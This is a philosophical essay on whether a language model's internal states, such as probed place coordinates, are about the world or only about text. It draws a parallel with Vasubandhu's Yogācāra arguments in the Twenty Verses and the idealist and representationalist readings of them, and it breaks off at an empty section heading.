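# Whether a language model's internal world model is about the world or only about its text: the Yogācāra idea of representation-only and the evidence from interpretability

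## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Researchers can often tell where a city lies from the numbers inside such a program. To estimate the latitude of Cairo, which is about 30 degrees north, a researcher gives the model the name "Cairo", records the numbers the model computes as it processes the name, and puts them into a simple formula called a probe. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied this method to the names of 39,585 places, including Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and the estimates were good enough to draw a recognisable map of the world.

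The Llama-2 models in that experiment had learned from text alone, so one can ask whether the state that yields the latitude is about the city of Cairo or only about how people use the word "Cairo".

The Indian Buddhist school Yogācāra asked the same kind of question about human experience some sixteen hundred years ago. We experience an orderly world of objects. Can we learn from that order about things outside the mind, or only about the mind's own representations? Yogācāra answered that what appears in experience is nothing but representation, a view called representation-only (*vijñapti-mātra*). Scholars still argue over how much that answer denies.

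### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "statistical relationship" might become "stat", "istical" and "relationship" (Williams, 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*). In training, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this across hundreds of billions of words.

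Suppose the training text reads "The capital of Egypt is Cairo". After "is", a network that prefers "Paris" gets a large correction and one that prefers "Cairo" gets a small one, but the procedure checks these predictions only against the text, not against any facts about Egypt. As Williams points out, if the most likely continuation of a sentence were false, this stage of training would not detect the error. Chat assistants usually go through a further stage, in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) relies heavily on this further stage to argue that a model's states can refer to the world.

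The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vectors using information from earlier tokens, so "Cairo" after "the Illinois town of" can have a different vector from "Cairo" after "the Nile flows through". An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one position in the text. In the Llama-2 models, it has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, depending on model size. The term "internal states" refers to activations, or patterns in them.

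A static word embedding is much cruder. It assigns each word a single vector, computed once from a record of which words occur together, and it has no layers and ignores the sentence the word appears in. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, notes that "sharp" gets the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". Similarly, Cairo in Egypt and Cairo in Illinois share one vector. Static vectors are a useful baseline because they place words that occur in similar contexts close together. If the static vector for "Cairo" already yields a rough latitude, then decoding a rough latitude from a language model is no evidence of sophisticated processing of the name. Barenholtz finds that a good part of what researchers have decoded from language models can also be decoded from static vectors, but adds that this does not show that language models lack world models.

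The probe itself is usually a weighted sum. If the activation for a place name is the list *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, the probe computes

latitude ≈ *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

and the researcher chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the sum comes out right for a set of places whose latitudes are known. The test is whether it also comes out right for places left out of that set. Researchers keep the formula simple for a good reason: a powerful enough function could work out the answer for itself from scraps. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a scavenger hunt. That somebody cleverer than you can follow the clues does not mean that you can, but if a child can follow them, you surely can too.

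A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's activations, but not that the model uses it, as Gurnee and Tegmark say of their own method. To test whether the model uses it, researchers perform interventions, in which they change an activation and see whether the output changes as expected. In an early case, researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews and found that the output of one unit, or "neuron", tracked whether a review was favourable. When they held that output at zero, the network wrote reviews that human readers judged negative, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive reviews. The corresponding test for Cairo would shift the activation in the direction that corresponds to "further north" in the probe and check whether this changes the model's answers about, say, the city's climate.

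Probes and interventions provide the main evidence that models contain "world models", a phrase with several meanings. The account of the review-writing network comes from *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025). Li and colleagues wrote the paper partly because they had watched heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by acting and receiving rewards, a world model predicts how an action will change the surroundings. In interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, the term often means only an internal state whose structure matches that of some part of the world, or of the process that produced the data. Such a state need not simulate anything. Good performance does not establish that a network has one. Li and colleagues observe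 that a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking them up in a long table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say the table models the game.

### Origin, structure and aboutness

Gurnee and Tegmark frame the issue as a choice between models learning "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" and learning something more coherent and grounded that reflects the real world. This framing is natural but confusing, because it combines at least three questions, and "only statistics" is a possible answer to each. "Coherent" describes how a set of states fits together, "grounded" describes their connection to something else, and "statistics" might describe either of these or just where the states came from.

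One question is where the Cairo state came from. For a model that learned from text alone, the answer "from the statistics of text" is true, and hardly anyone disputes it. People do dispute whether the network had to work out the latitude or whether it was already present in the word associations. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough model of matters from social structure to geography, so a map inside a network may have been in the data all along. Either answer describes the state's history and leaves open what the state is like now, just as a cartographer who worked entirely from travellers' letters could still have drawn a map.

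Asking what the state is like now means asking about its structure. A single activation has no interesting structure by itself, so one has to look at how the states for many places are arranged and ask what the arrangement matches. Here "only statistics" means that the arrangement follows which names appear together in text, and matches geography only as far as those patterns do. The patterns and the geography can differ. Places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, so word associations are good for sorting places into countries but, as Barenholtz argues, are little help in locating a place within its country. A model that represented only which country each place belongs to would put Cairo and Aswan at the same point, though Aswan is some six degrees further south. A probe could still give a passable latitude for both, because it would have learned where Egypt is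 from the known latitudes the researcher trained it on. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this worry about their own results, and experiments can test it.

Even if the arrangement matches the map very well, is the Cairo state about Cairo? This third question concerns aboutness, or which thing in the world is the state's external referent. Coelho Mollo and Millière call a state's connection to such a referent referential grounding, and they distinguish it from relational grounding, which concerns how words relate to other words. A match in structure is not enough to supply a referent, because unrelated things can easily match in structure. Williams imagines a frog in whose brain the distances between certain patterns of activity happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, yet nobody would say that the frog's brain represents the asteroids.

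The problem is worse with Cairo, because there is a plausible rival candidate for what the model's states are about. The pattern in how people use place names resembles geography. The model's states may therefore match that pattern, which is what training rewarded, and match the earth's surface as a side effect. On that view, "only statistics" means that the states are about text.

Whether a model's internal state is about the world or only about text matters even when the outputs are the same, because it determines what counts as an error. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news travels slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that hasn't been retrained also keeps answering "Warsaw". Nothing inside the model has changed, but its answer is now wrong if the task is to name Poland's capital, and still right if the task is to supply the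 most likely next word.

The three questions are related, but answering one does not settle the others, as the debate about reference shows. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes the two sides. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold that a system that learns from linguistic form alone lacks the connection between form and meaning. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that the words in the training text have a history of people using them to refer to things, and that a later user can inherit the reference, much as a person can refer to Napoleon after only reading about him. Both sides agree on where the model's states come from. Each side's verdict on what those states are about depends mostly on its theory of what makes anything refer.

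Interventions also fail to settle whether a model's internal states represent the world or only its text. They can show that a model relies on a state, which a probe cannot, but that state could concern word use. Yetman argues from probes and interventions that some language models work by means of representations, but stays neutral on whether these represent the world or only features of text. That neutrality seems right if probes and interventions are the only evidence.

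### Yogācāra

Yogācāra and Madhyamaka are the two major philosophical traditions of Mahāyāna Buddhism that began in India. Yogācāra's founders, or first systematisers, were Asaṅga and Vasubandhu, brothers or half-brothers who lived around the fourth to fifth century. Vasubandhu's *Twenty Verses* defends representation-only against realist objections, and his *Thirty Verses* summarises the school's doctrines. Dignāga, in the late fifth and early sixth centuries, and Dharmakīrti, perhaps a century later, worked mainly on logic and the theory of knowledge. In the *Investigation of the Percept*, a treatise of eight verses, Dignāga argues that the object of a cognition cannot be an external thing. He holds that a form appearing within cognition is both what we perceive and what causes us to perceive it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Yogācāra* (2024), which gives these dates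 and works, describes the priority the school grants the mind as "epistemological or ontological", and interpreters have long disagreed about which it is. Idealist interpreters think Yogācāra denies that external objects exist, while representationalists think it claims only that we know nothing but representations, which leaves room for things beyond them.

Yogācāra arguments resemble those about the Cairo question in that someone starts from an orderly internal presentation and asks what that order lets us conclude about anything outside it. Questions of origin, structure and aboutness all arise. The school traces experience to seeds (*bīja*), dispositions that past experience has left in an unnoticed level of mind, the storehouse consciousness (*ālayavijñāna*). It has to explain why experience that grows from seeds should look like a stable world, and what a perception is of, which is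 Dignāga's topic. "Only representation" is as ambiguous as "only statistics", since one could accept that every appearance grows from a seed and still wonder whether anything external corresponds to it. The cases differ in that a person cannot step outside experience to compare it with its object, whereas a researcher can compare a model's states with an atlas. This makes questions of structure far easier to settle for models than for minds. It helps less with aboutness, because the same states may also match the text.

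*For all intents and purposes (the ecology)* (The Immanent Frame, 2025) draws on Yogācāra to reflect on the place of language models in the contemporary world. Although Yogācāra is a theory of experience and a model's activations are lists of numbers, comparing the arguments does not require assuming that models have experiences. Yetman points out that representation, in the sense interpretability needs, does not require consciousness. Coelho Mollo and Millière make their case for reference without claiming that models understand anything or have any mental properties.

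## Vasubandhu's argument that experience is only representation

Vasubandhu wrote the *Twenty Verses* (*Viṃśikā*) as a debate with a realist, and added a prose commentary. *Materials Toward the Study of Vasubandhu's Viṁśikā (I)* (Silk 2016) translates both from the Sanskrit, using "manifestation" for *vijñapti* where other scholars use "representation" or "cognition".

The text opens by quoting a line of scripture that the whole world of rebirth is mind-only. Vasubandhu explains that "mind", "thought", "cognition" and "representation" are synonyms, and that "only" rules out external objects. He says that a cognition arises looking like an external object, just as a person with an eye disease sees hairs or a second moon that aren't there.

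By itself this example proves very little, since showing that some experiences have no object doesn't show that none has one. Kellner and Taber (2014), in *Studies in Yogācāra-Vijñānavāda idealism I*, consider it too weak to count as an argument and read it as a statement of the thesis with a first reason for taking it seriously. The main argument begins with the realist's objections.

### The realist's four demands

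The realist seizes on what is odd about the hairs. Only the patient sees them, and they do nothing that hair does. Villages and meals are different. In verse 2 the realist names four features of ordinary experience and asks how experience could have them if no external object produced it:

- Place: a village appears in one spot and not everywhere.
- Time: it appears there at some times and not always.
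- Sharing: everyone present sees it, whereas only the patient sees the hairs.
- Efficacy: food relieves hunger and weapons wound, but dreamed food and dreamed weapons do neither.

Each demand assumes that experience could not have a certain feature without an external object. A single counterexample would refute such a claim, so Vasubandhu needs only one case for each demand in which something merely apparent has the feature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu* points out, he doesn't have to show that dreams and hallucinations are generally orderly, which would be absurd.

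Vasubandhu uses dreams to show that an experience can have a definite place and time without an external object. A dreamer sees a village, a grove, a man or a woman at a particular place and moment, though none of them is there. Finnigan (2017) gives an everyday example in *Buddhist Idealism*. If a blue wren appears in a dream, the blue usually stays on its feathers as it flits about, rather than spreading over the whole scene.

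Dreams are private, so to explain shared experience Vasubandhu turns to the hungry ghosts (*preta*) of Buddhist cosmology, beings tormented by hunger and thirst. Where there is a river of water, they all see a river of pus, guarded by figures with staffs and swords. They see the same thing because of karma, the principle that a person's intentional acts later bring about experiences that fit the acts' moral quality. The ghosts acted in similar ways in the past, so they now have similar experiences, even though there is no pus in front of them.

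Vasubandhu answers the demand about efficacy with the example of a wet dream, in which a man ejaculates without a partner. Finnigan objects that this answer begs the question just as one version of the demand does. A realist who assumes that drinking lowers the level of real water in a real cup already assumes the conclusion, and Vasubandhu likewise assumes that the semen is real. A fairer version of the demand mentions only experiences: water appears, one seems to drink, less water appears in the cup, and the thirst goes. Vasubandhu can then answer as he did for place and time, because dreams contain such sequences too.

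The wet dream is still a better example than it looks, because its effect lasts after waking. The realist had objected that what happens in dreams has no effect on waking life, so that a man who dreams of dinner wakes up hungry. One can describe the wet dream without assuming anything about matter, as a dreamed event that leads to a waking experience of its result.

### The guardians of hell

Because these cases are separate, a realist could still object that nothing unreal has all four features together. Vasubandhu answers in verse 4 with the example of the Buddhist hells. The inmates all see guardians, dogs, crows and moving mountains of iron at definite places and times, and suffer because of them, but Vasubandhu says the guardians do not exist.

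The realist asks why the guardians should not be real beings. Vasubandhu answers that anyone born in hell is there to suffer, and the guardians don't suffer. If the burning iron ground hurt them as it hurts the inmates, they could hardly stand on it and torture others. If they were inmates of the same size and strength, nobody would fear them so much. The realist points out that animals are said to be born in heaven, so perhaps animals or ghosts serve as guardians in hell. Vasubandhu replies that the animals in heaven earned its pleasures by their past deeds and enjoy them, while the guardians do not suffer the pains of hell.

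The realist then gives up the claim that the guardians are living beings and makes them lumps of matter. The inmates' own karma produces material elements, which take on the colour, size and shape of guardians and wave their arms to frighten people. This leads to the most interesting move in the first part of the text. In verse 6 Vasubandhu asks why, if someone's deeds can produce and move matter, they should not transform the mind directly. Verse 7 sharpens the question. Both sides agree that a deed leaves its trace in the mind of the person who did it. The realist's chain of causes runs

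deed → trace in the mind → matter shaped like a guardian → experience of a guardian

and Vasubandhu's runs

deed → trace in the mind → experience of a guardian.

Vasubandhu asks why the result should occur somewhere other than where the trace is. Positing matter adds nothing to the explanation. His argument relies on the rule that, of two theories that explain the same facts, we should prefer the one that needs fewer kinds of thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Yogācāra, Mark Siderits, a philosopher who works on Buddhist thought, calls this rule the "principle of lightness".

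This is a serious argument against Vasubandhu's Buddhist opponents, and it applies beyond hell because they also believed that karma shapes the surroundings into which beings are born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Vasubandhu gives the example of a mudslide that destroys one house and spares the one next door. If karma explains who loses a house, and karma works through the mind, one can ask what physical mud adds to the explanation.

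Finnigan notes that the explanation of the ghosts' agreement will not persuade a reader who doesn't believe in karma. The simplicity argument is even less persuasive to such a reader, because it works only if a sufficient mental cause is already in place. Without karma, the realist's explanation begins with matter, which is then no longer a superfluous middle step. Vasubandhu's argument still supports the more modest conclusion that agreement among observers does not by its nature require a common object. This follows if the story about the ghosts and the inmates is coherent, even if they don't exist.

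### Atoms and wholes

The realist next appeals to the authority of the Buddha, who spoke of the eye and visible form, the ear and sound, and so on, which seems to commit him to external things. Vasubandhu answers that the Buddha was adapting his teaching to his listeners. By "eye" and "form" he meant a seed in the mind and the appearance that grows from it, and he was teaching them that there is no separate self who does the seeing. Vasubandhu argues in verses 11 to 15 that the words shouldn't be taken literally because nobody can give a coherent account of what the external object would be.

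Suppose that a blue pot causes someone to see blue. The pot might be a single whole over and above its parts, as the Hindu school Vaiśeṣika held. Vasubandhu quickly dismisses this because no one perceives a whole apart from its parts. The pot might instead be many atoms that we perceive one by one, where an atom is the smallest piece of matter and has no parts. But no one perceives single atoms either. Most of the argument concerns the remaining possibility, that the pot is a cluster of atoms.

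Suppose an atom has six others touching it, on its four sides and above and below. If each touches it at a different place, the atom has six parts and so is not an atom. If they all touch it at the same place, all seven are in the same location and take up no more room than one. Adding more atoms would not take up any more room, so no cluster could ever grow large enough to see.

The Vaibhāṣikas of Kashmir, a Buddhist school that accepted atoms, replied that atoms never join because they have no parts, and that only clusters of atoms join. Vasubandhu asked what a cluster is besides its atoms. The Vaibhāṣikas agreed that it is nothing more, so it is hard to see how clusters could join if atoms never do.

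Verse 14 raises the same problem without appealing to contact. When the sun rises, an object is bright on one side and dark on the other. If an atom is lit this way, it has parts. If it has no sides, it cannot cast a shadow or stop another atom from moving into its place, and neither can a cluster that is nothing more than such atoms.

Verse 15 argues against a realist who drops atoms and says that the object is one undivided, extended thing. If it were, a single footstep would cross all of it, because no part would be nearer than another. Nobody could see its near side without seeing its far side. An elephant and a horse standing on it would be in the same place, with no gap between them. Water creatures too small to see would be as visible as large animals of the same form, because they could not have fewer parts. Extended things must therefore be divisible, and dividing them leads back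 to atoms, which Vasubandhu has already argued are incoherent.

The step most open to attack is the inference that an atom with sides must have parts. An opponent could reply that an atom is still one thing if we can tell its left from its right in thought but nothing could ever separate them. Vasubandhu's Buddhist opponents could not easily give this reply, because their own tradition treated anything composite as ultimately unreal and needed its basic elements to be strictly single. Someone who thinks that composite things are real, or that matter is infinitely divisible, can accept much of the argument and still believe that a pot exists outside the mind.

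Kellner and Taber doubt that Vasubandhu regarded these verses as conclusive. If he had shown external objects to be impossible, the rest of the treatise would be unnecessary, including his careful replies to the four demands. Yet in the next verse he takes the realist's appeal to perception seriously.

### Perception, memory and waking up

In verse 16, the realist argues that we decide what exists by recognised means of knowledge, chiefly perception. If there is no external object, the realist asks, what makes us aware that we are seeing something right now?

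Vasubandhu first answers that dreamers have this awareness too. He then argues that it comes after the perception it is about. When someone looks at a pot, a visual cognition occurs. A separate mental cognition forms the thought "I am seeing this" only once the visual cognition is over, so the person is no longer seeing the pot when the thought occurs. Many Buddhists also held that everything lasts only for an instant and is then replaced by a similar successor, so for them the pot that was there at the moment of seeing has gone as well. The thought that one perceives an object is therefore never itself a perception of that object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Yogācāra compares this with the time-lag argument in modern philosophy, which also uses the delay between an object and our awareness of it to deny that we perceive objects directly.

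The argument weakens the claim that perception alone proves its objects exist, but it leaves open whether something was there a moment earlier, when the visual cognition occurred. On the usual account, Sautrāntika Buddhists held a view that allows for this. They thought we are in direct contact only with mental representations and infer external things as the causes that these representations resemble. A realist who falls back on that position is relying on inference instead of perception, and must say which features of experience support the inference. The obvious candidates are the four features in verse 2.

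The realist responds to the delay by appealing to memory. The realist argues that one can remember only what one has experienced, so if the later thought recalls an object, someone must have seen that object earlier. Vasubandhu agrees that memory needs an earlier experience, but denies that the experience needs an external object. On his account, a visual representation that looks like a pot arises and produces a memory that looks the same, so the memory is evidence only for the earlier representation.

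The realist next objects that we know dreams are unreal. If waking life were the same, we would know that too, but we do not. Vasubandhu replies in verse 17 that a dreamer does not know a dream is unreal until he wakes. He adds that ordinary people are asleep in a deeper sense, because out of long habit they take appearances for external things, and they will understand their mistake only when they reach Buddhist awakening.

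The claim that dreamers don't know they are dreaming is a little too strong, since some people do realise it mid-dream. But Vasubandhu needs only the weaker point that a dream can fool someone completely, which is plainly true. So failing to notice anything wrong is no evidence that nothing is wrong, though it doesn't show that something is wrong either. The dreamer discovers his mistake when he wakes and compares the dream with his bedroom. Vasubandhu says that spiritual awakening allows a similar comparison for waking life, but a reader who has not had that insight can't use it as evidence.

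### How minds affect one another

In verse 18, Vasubandhu explains how a good teacher or a bad friend can make a difference if nobody has a body or a voice. He says that minds influence one another directly. Each person is a stream of momentary mental events, and an event in one stream can cause an event in another. On the usual account of a conversation, a thought in the speaker's mind moves the mouth, the mouth makes a sound, and the sound reaches the listener's ear and produces a thought. Vasubandhu keeps the two thoughts but removes the physical steps between them, as he did with the guardians of hell.

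Vasubandhu explains even killing as the effect of one mind on another. The realist asks how a butcher can be guilty of a ram's death if there is no knife and no ram's body. Vasubandhu answers that an event in the butcher's mind disrupts the ram's life force, and the ram's stream of experience breaks off. He compares this to demons making people lose their memory by mental power alone. He also cites a story the Buddha told about sages whose anger emptied forests of living beings. The Buddha used the story to show that mental violence is worse than physical or verbal violence. Vasubandhu argues that this lesson would not follow if spirits had done the killing for the sages.

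The realist also asks why good and bad deeds in a dream do not have the same karmic results as deeds done while awake, if both are only representation. Vasubandhu replies that sleep dulls the mind, so the results are different. He never held that waking life is a dream, and this answer allows him to distinguish the two without bringing back external objects.

Vasubandhu also did not hold that only his own mind exists. Much of what a person experiences is caused by other minds, which are outside that person's own mental stream. If "external" simply meant "outside my own mind", representation-only would contradict verse 18. The last objection in the text raises this issue through the question of whether people said to read other minds really know them. Vasubandhu replies that ordinary people know other minds only in a distorted way, as they know their own, and that only a buddha knows either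 as it is. Kellner and Taber observe that he does not deny that such knowledge is of something outside the knower's stream, and they conclude that his target is specifically physical objects.

The simplicity argument favors theories with fewer kinds of thing, so it implies that the best theory would have only one mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Yogācāra raises this as a problem particular to the school. Vasubandhu had strong reasons to reject that conclusion, above all the Mahāyāna aim of liberating all beings, but simplicity was not one of them. A realist may fairly ask why simplicity should count against the existence of pots but not of other people.

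### Do dreams borrow from waking life?

The *Twenty Verses* relies heavily on dreams, so the most direct way to attack it is to explain dreams differently. Nyāya, a Hindu school that specialised in logic and the theory of knowledge and defended the reality of external objects, treated a dream as a kind of false memory. Someone who dreams of an elephant has seen real elephants, and the dream puts them in the wrong time and place. On this account, dreams would depend on external objects rather than show that experience can do without them, and a mind that had never met any would have nothing to dream about.

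There are reasons to doubt that dreams are memories. *Nyaya Theory of Knowledge*, a modern exposition of the school, calls the school's view that they are memories defective, because people who recall a dream say that they saw things in it, not that they remembered them. A work of the allied Vaiśeṣika school, *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali*, describes people with too much bile who dream of mountains of gold, and allows that some dreams present objects never perceived before. But Nyāya has a decent answer to the golden mountain, which is that the dreamer has seen gold and mountains before, and the dream combines them in a new way.

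Vasubandhu does better to grant that dreams borrow from waking experience. He uses dreams as counterexamples, so he needs only a village that appears in a definite place when no village is there, and a village remembered from last year serves as well as an invented one. The realist can, however, retreat to a weaker claim, that orderly experience requires an external object at some time, if not now. Finnigan reads the exchange about memory in verse 17 as Vasubandhu's answer to this claim, which is that the waking experience from which the dream borrows may itself have been only a representation. So the borrowing shows that dreams depend on waking experience, but leaves open whether waking experience depends on anything external.

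A realist will ask where the first experience got its content. Yogācārins answer that there was no first experience, because each one grew from seeds left by earlier experience. Whether this is a satisfactory explanation or only postpones the question depends on the theory of seeds, and the dream example can't settle it.

Nyāya's objection is much more damaging to a bolder argument that later Buddhists defended, which says that waking cognitions have no external objects because they are cognitions, like dream cognitions. If dreams borrow from waking life but not the reverse, the two differ in the respect that matters, and one can't simply apply a conclusion about dreams to waking life. Uddyotakara, of the Nyāya school, and Kumārila, another Hindu critic of Buddhism, both attacked the inference. Kellner and Taber think it is a mistake to read this argument into Vasubandhu's opening verse,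 since it would expose him to obvious objections that he gives no sign of knowing how to answer.

Nyāya philosophers could also appeal to practical success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Concepts in Classical Indian Philosophy*, Vātsyāyana, who wrote in the later fifth century, held that we cannot respond to objects successfully without knowledge of them. A natural conclusion is that perceptions that reliably guide us to water must be perceptions of real water. This repeats the demand for efficacy, and Vasubandhu's answer still applies. Finding the water, drinking it and feeling better are also experiences, and he has already allowed that experiences can be regularly connected.

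Taken alone, the replies show that order in place and time, agreement among observers and practical efficacy do not prove an external object, since each could be present without one. The realist can still argue from probability, because waking life is far longer, steadier and more detailed than any dream, and external objects may be the best explanation of that. To answer this argument, Vasubandhu needs his own explanation of why experience is so orderly, which a counterexample can't provide.

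## Idealist, representationalist and other readings of the claim

Counterexamples such as the dreamed village show that orderly experience does not prove the existence of external objects. Did Vasubandhu also believe that there are none? Modern scholars have argued about this for decades, partly because "only representation" can express several different claims. Finnigan separates three of them:

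- Objects of perception: what we take to be external objects are only appearances in awareness.
- Causes of perception: those appearances have mental causes.
- Ultimate reality: the mental cause is more fundamentally real than the appearances.

Vasubandhu almost certainly accepted the claims about objects and causes, since his school traces perceptions to seeds in the storehouse consciousness. Scholars disagree about what follows from them. Readers traditionally took the claim about objects to mean that external objects do not exist, and the claim about causes to mean that everything is mental. But even if the village you see is an appearance in your mind, there may also be a village outside it.

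The dispute is more about Vasubandhu than about Yogācāra as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Yogācāra, the school's earliest writings lack the mind-only doctrine, and its foundational treatise, the *Yogācārabhūmi*, mostly assumes an external world. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Yogācāra* mention the scholar Yamabe's suggestion that Vasubandhu wavers in the *Twenty Verses* between limiting what we can know and denying that external things exist.

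### Two meanings of "representationalist"

Scholars use the word "representationalist" both for an ancient Buddhist theory and for a modern interpretation of Vasubandhu. The ancient theory is that of the Sautrāntikas, who rejected the Vaibhāṣika view that perception puts us in direct contact with external things. On the usual account, they held that we infer a pot from our idea of it. So the theory asserts that the pot exists, that it causes the idea and that the idea is like it. (In Vasubandhu's time the Sautrāntikas did not yet have a single agreed system.)

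On the modern representationalist reading, Vasubandhu accepts this view of what we are aware of but does not draw the inference. He neither affirms nor denies that there is a pot. He can't be defending the Sautrāntika theory in the *Twenty Verses*, because he argues there that we can explain perception without external causes.

The Sautrāntika view that we know only our ideas directly and infer the things behind them could lead to idealism, because a critic can ask whether we need the inference. The philosopher Dan Arnold argues that Dharmakīrti's idealism rests on the same theory of knowledge as the Sautrāntika view. If he is right, an idealist and a Sautrāntika could agree about everything that appears to them and differ only over whether to infer anything more.

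Kellner and Taber quote Bruce Hall's 1986 objection to translating *vijñapti* as "representation". Hall says the translation seems to imply a representation of something, presumably an external object, but he thinks Vasubandhu aims to show that *vijñapti* is enough to make sense of perception and that an external referent is superfluous. Lambert Schmithausen prefers "representation" because it covers the act of cognition, its content and unconscious processes. Kellner and Taber choose "cognition" because *vijñapti* mostly refers to mental events in the *Twenty Verses*.

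Hall's warning is fair, but the translation is usable if we don't assume that every representation represents something that exists, since a map can show an imaginary place such as Atlantis.

### The case that Vasubandhu does not deny external objects

Some scholars, including Alex Wayman and Thomas Kochumuttom, think Yogācāra sets limits on what we can know but does not deny that something exists beyond them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this kind of reading with the philosophy of Immanuel Kant, who held that reality exists independently of our minds but that we have no access to it as it is in itself.

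In an influential 1988 reading, Richard Hayes thinks Vasubandhu shows that factors within consciousness can account for all of our experience. This makes external objects unnecessary but doesn't show that they don't exist. An obvious objection is that Vasubandhu says the word "only" is there to rule out objects. Hayes replies that Vasubandhu may be leaving them out of his theory of experience without denying their existence. Hall reads the doctrine as practical advice to suspend judgement: "Stop at the bare percept".

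Claus Oetke made the point more precisely in 1992. He thinks Vasubandhu is arguing that no material body is an object of our experience. If *M* stands for "is a material body" and *O* for "is an object of our experience", the claim is

¬∃*x* (*Mx* ∧ *Ox*),

which means that nothing is both. It does not entail

¬∃*x* *Mx*,

which means that there are no material bodies. Nobody can see a planet of another star with the naked eye, but there are thousands of such planets. To reach the idealist conclusion, Vasubandhu would need a further premise, that every material body is an object of our experience. Oetke observes that he never states one.

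The logic is sound, but it may not fit the verses about atoms. Oetke reads them as showing only that the things we experience are not wholes or clusters of atoms. Yet the argument about an atom with six neighbours has no premise about experience. If partless atoms can't combine into something extended, they can't do so whether or not anyone perceives them. Oetke's distinction fits Dignāga better, who argues that atoms cannot be what we perceive and does not ask whether the idea of an atom is coherent.

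Kellner and Taber defend the idealist reading but concede that Vasubandhu offers no direct proof of idealism like that of George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish philosopher who denied the existence of matter. Berkeley argues almost at once that a house or a mountain is a collection of colours, shapes and other qualities, which can exist only in a mind that perceives them. Even Vasubandhu's verses on atoms answer an objection about what the Buddha taught.

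### The idealist case

Kellner and Taber nevertheless doubt that one can stop where Hayes does. If we can explain all our perceptions without material objects, we may have no evidence left that such objects exist. Without evidence, there seems to be no reason to believe in them, and the reader can draw the conclusion that Vasubandhu left unstated.

Parts of the text also fit badly with a suspension of judgement. Vasubandhu says that the guardians of hell do not exist, rather than leaving open whether they are material beings. Later he explains how a butcher can kill a ram although neither has a body. He would not need this explanation if he took no position on whether bodies exist. This seems to me the best evidence in the text for the idealist reading. Later Buddhist and Hindu critics also took the school to deny external objects.

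Other idealist readers rely on different arguments. Mark Siderits points to Vasubandhu's preference for the theory with fewer kinds of thing. But according to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a storehouse consciousness full of seeds and hidden causal processes may not be simpler overall. Matthew Kapstein finds an argument by elimination in the verses on atoms: external objects would have to consist of atoms, there can be no atoms, and so there are no external objects. That argument works only if Vasubandhu has considered every possible account of matter. Schmithausen supports the idealist reading from the wording and doctrines of Yogācāra texts. Schmithausen, Kellner and Taber also suspect that some scholars resist the idealist reading because they don't want to attribute to an important school a view that few philosophers now accept.

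Kellner and Taber add an explanation of how the whole of the *Twenty Verses* could be one argument for idealism. Their model is the last chapter of Vasubandhu's earlier commentary on the *Treasury of Abhidharma*, where he plainly denies that something exists, arguing that there is no self.

In that chapter, someone asks how we know that the word "self" refers only to a series of mental and bodily events. Vasubandhu answers that neither perception nor inference reveals anything more. As an example of a good inference, he describes a blind man who turns his attention to an object in good light and still sees nothing, so seeing must also require a working sense of sight. He says we have no comparable reason to infer a self.

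Vasubandhu then argues against the Vātsīputrīyas, fellow Buddhists who thought the Buddha had taught that there is a "person" neither the same as body and mind nor different from them. He says this is incoherent, so the Buddha cannot have meant it. Other philosophers inferred a self from memory, from the thought "I", and from the need for someone to act and later experience the results. He explains each of these by causal connections within the series of events. Since he finds no evidence of a self in perception, scripture or inference, he concludes that there isn't one.

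Logicians call this an argument from ignorance, because it infers that something does not exist from the lack of evidence for it. Kellner and Taber find the same argument in the *Twenty Verses*:

1. If external objects existed, inference, scripture or perception would reveal them.
2. Inference does not, because the four features of ordinary experience have other possible explanations (verses 2 to 7).
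3. Scripture does not, because the Buddha was adapting his words to his listeners (verses 8 to 15).
4. Perception does not, because dreamers also think they are perceiving objects, and the thought "I perceived this" comes too late (verses 16 and 17).
5. Therefore there are no external objects.

This explains the otherwise puzzling place of the verses on atoms. Like the attack on the "person", they rely on the idea that the Buddha would not have taught something incoherent. It also explains why Vasubandhu discusses perception after apparently showing that matter is impossible. He never states the conclusion himself, and Kellner and Taber suggest a religious reason. He believed that only a buddha fully understands representation-only, so he may have preferred to undermine the reasons for denying it than to try to prove it directly.

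Their interpretation has some outside support. The Nyāya critic Uddyotakara attacks a Buddhist argument that there is no self "because it is not apprehended", so at least one opponent recognised this pattern in Buddhist writing. But this supports their account of the chapter on the self more than their account of the *Twenty Verses*. The first premise is also hard to find in that text. The closest remark is that we decide what exists by the recognised means of knowledge, which Vasubandhu attributes to the realist.

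### Is the argument from ignorance sound?

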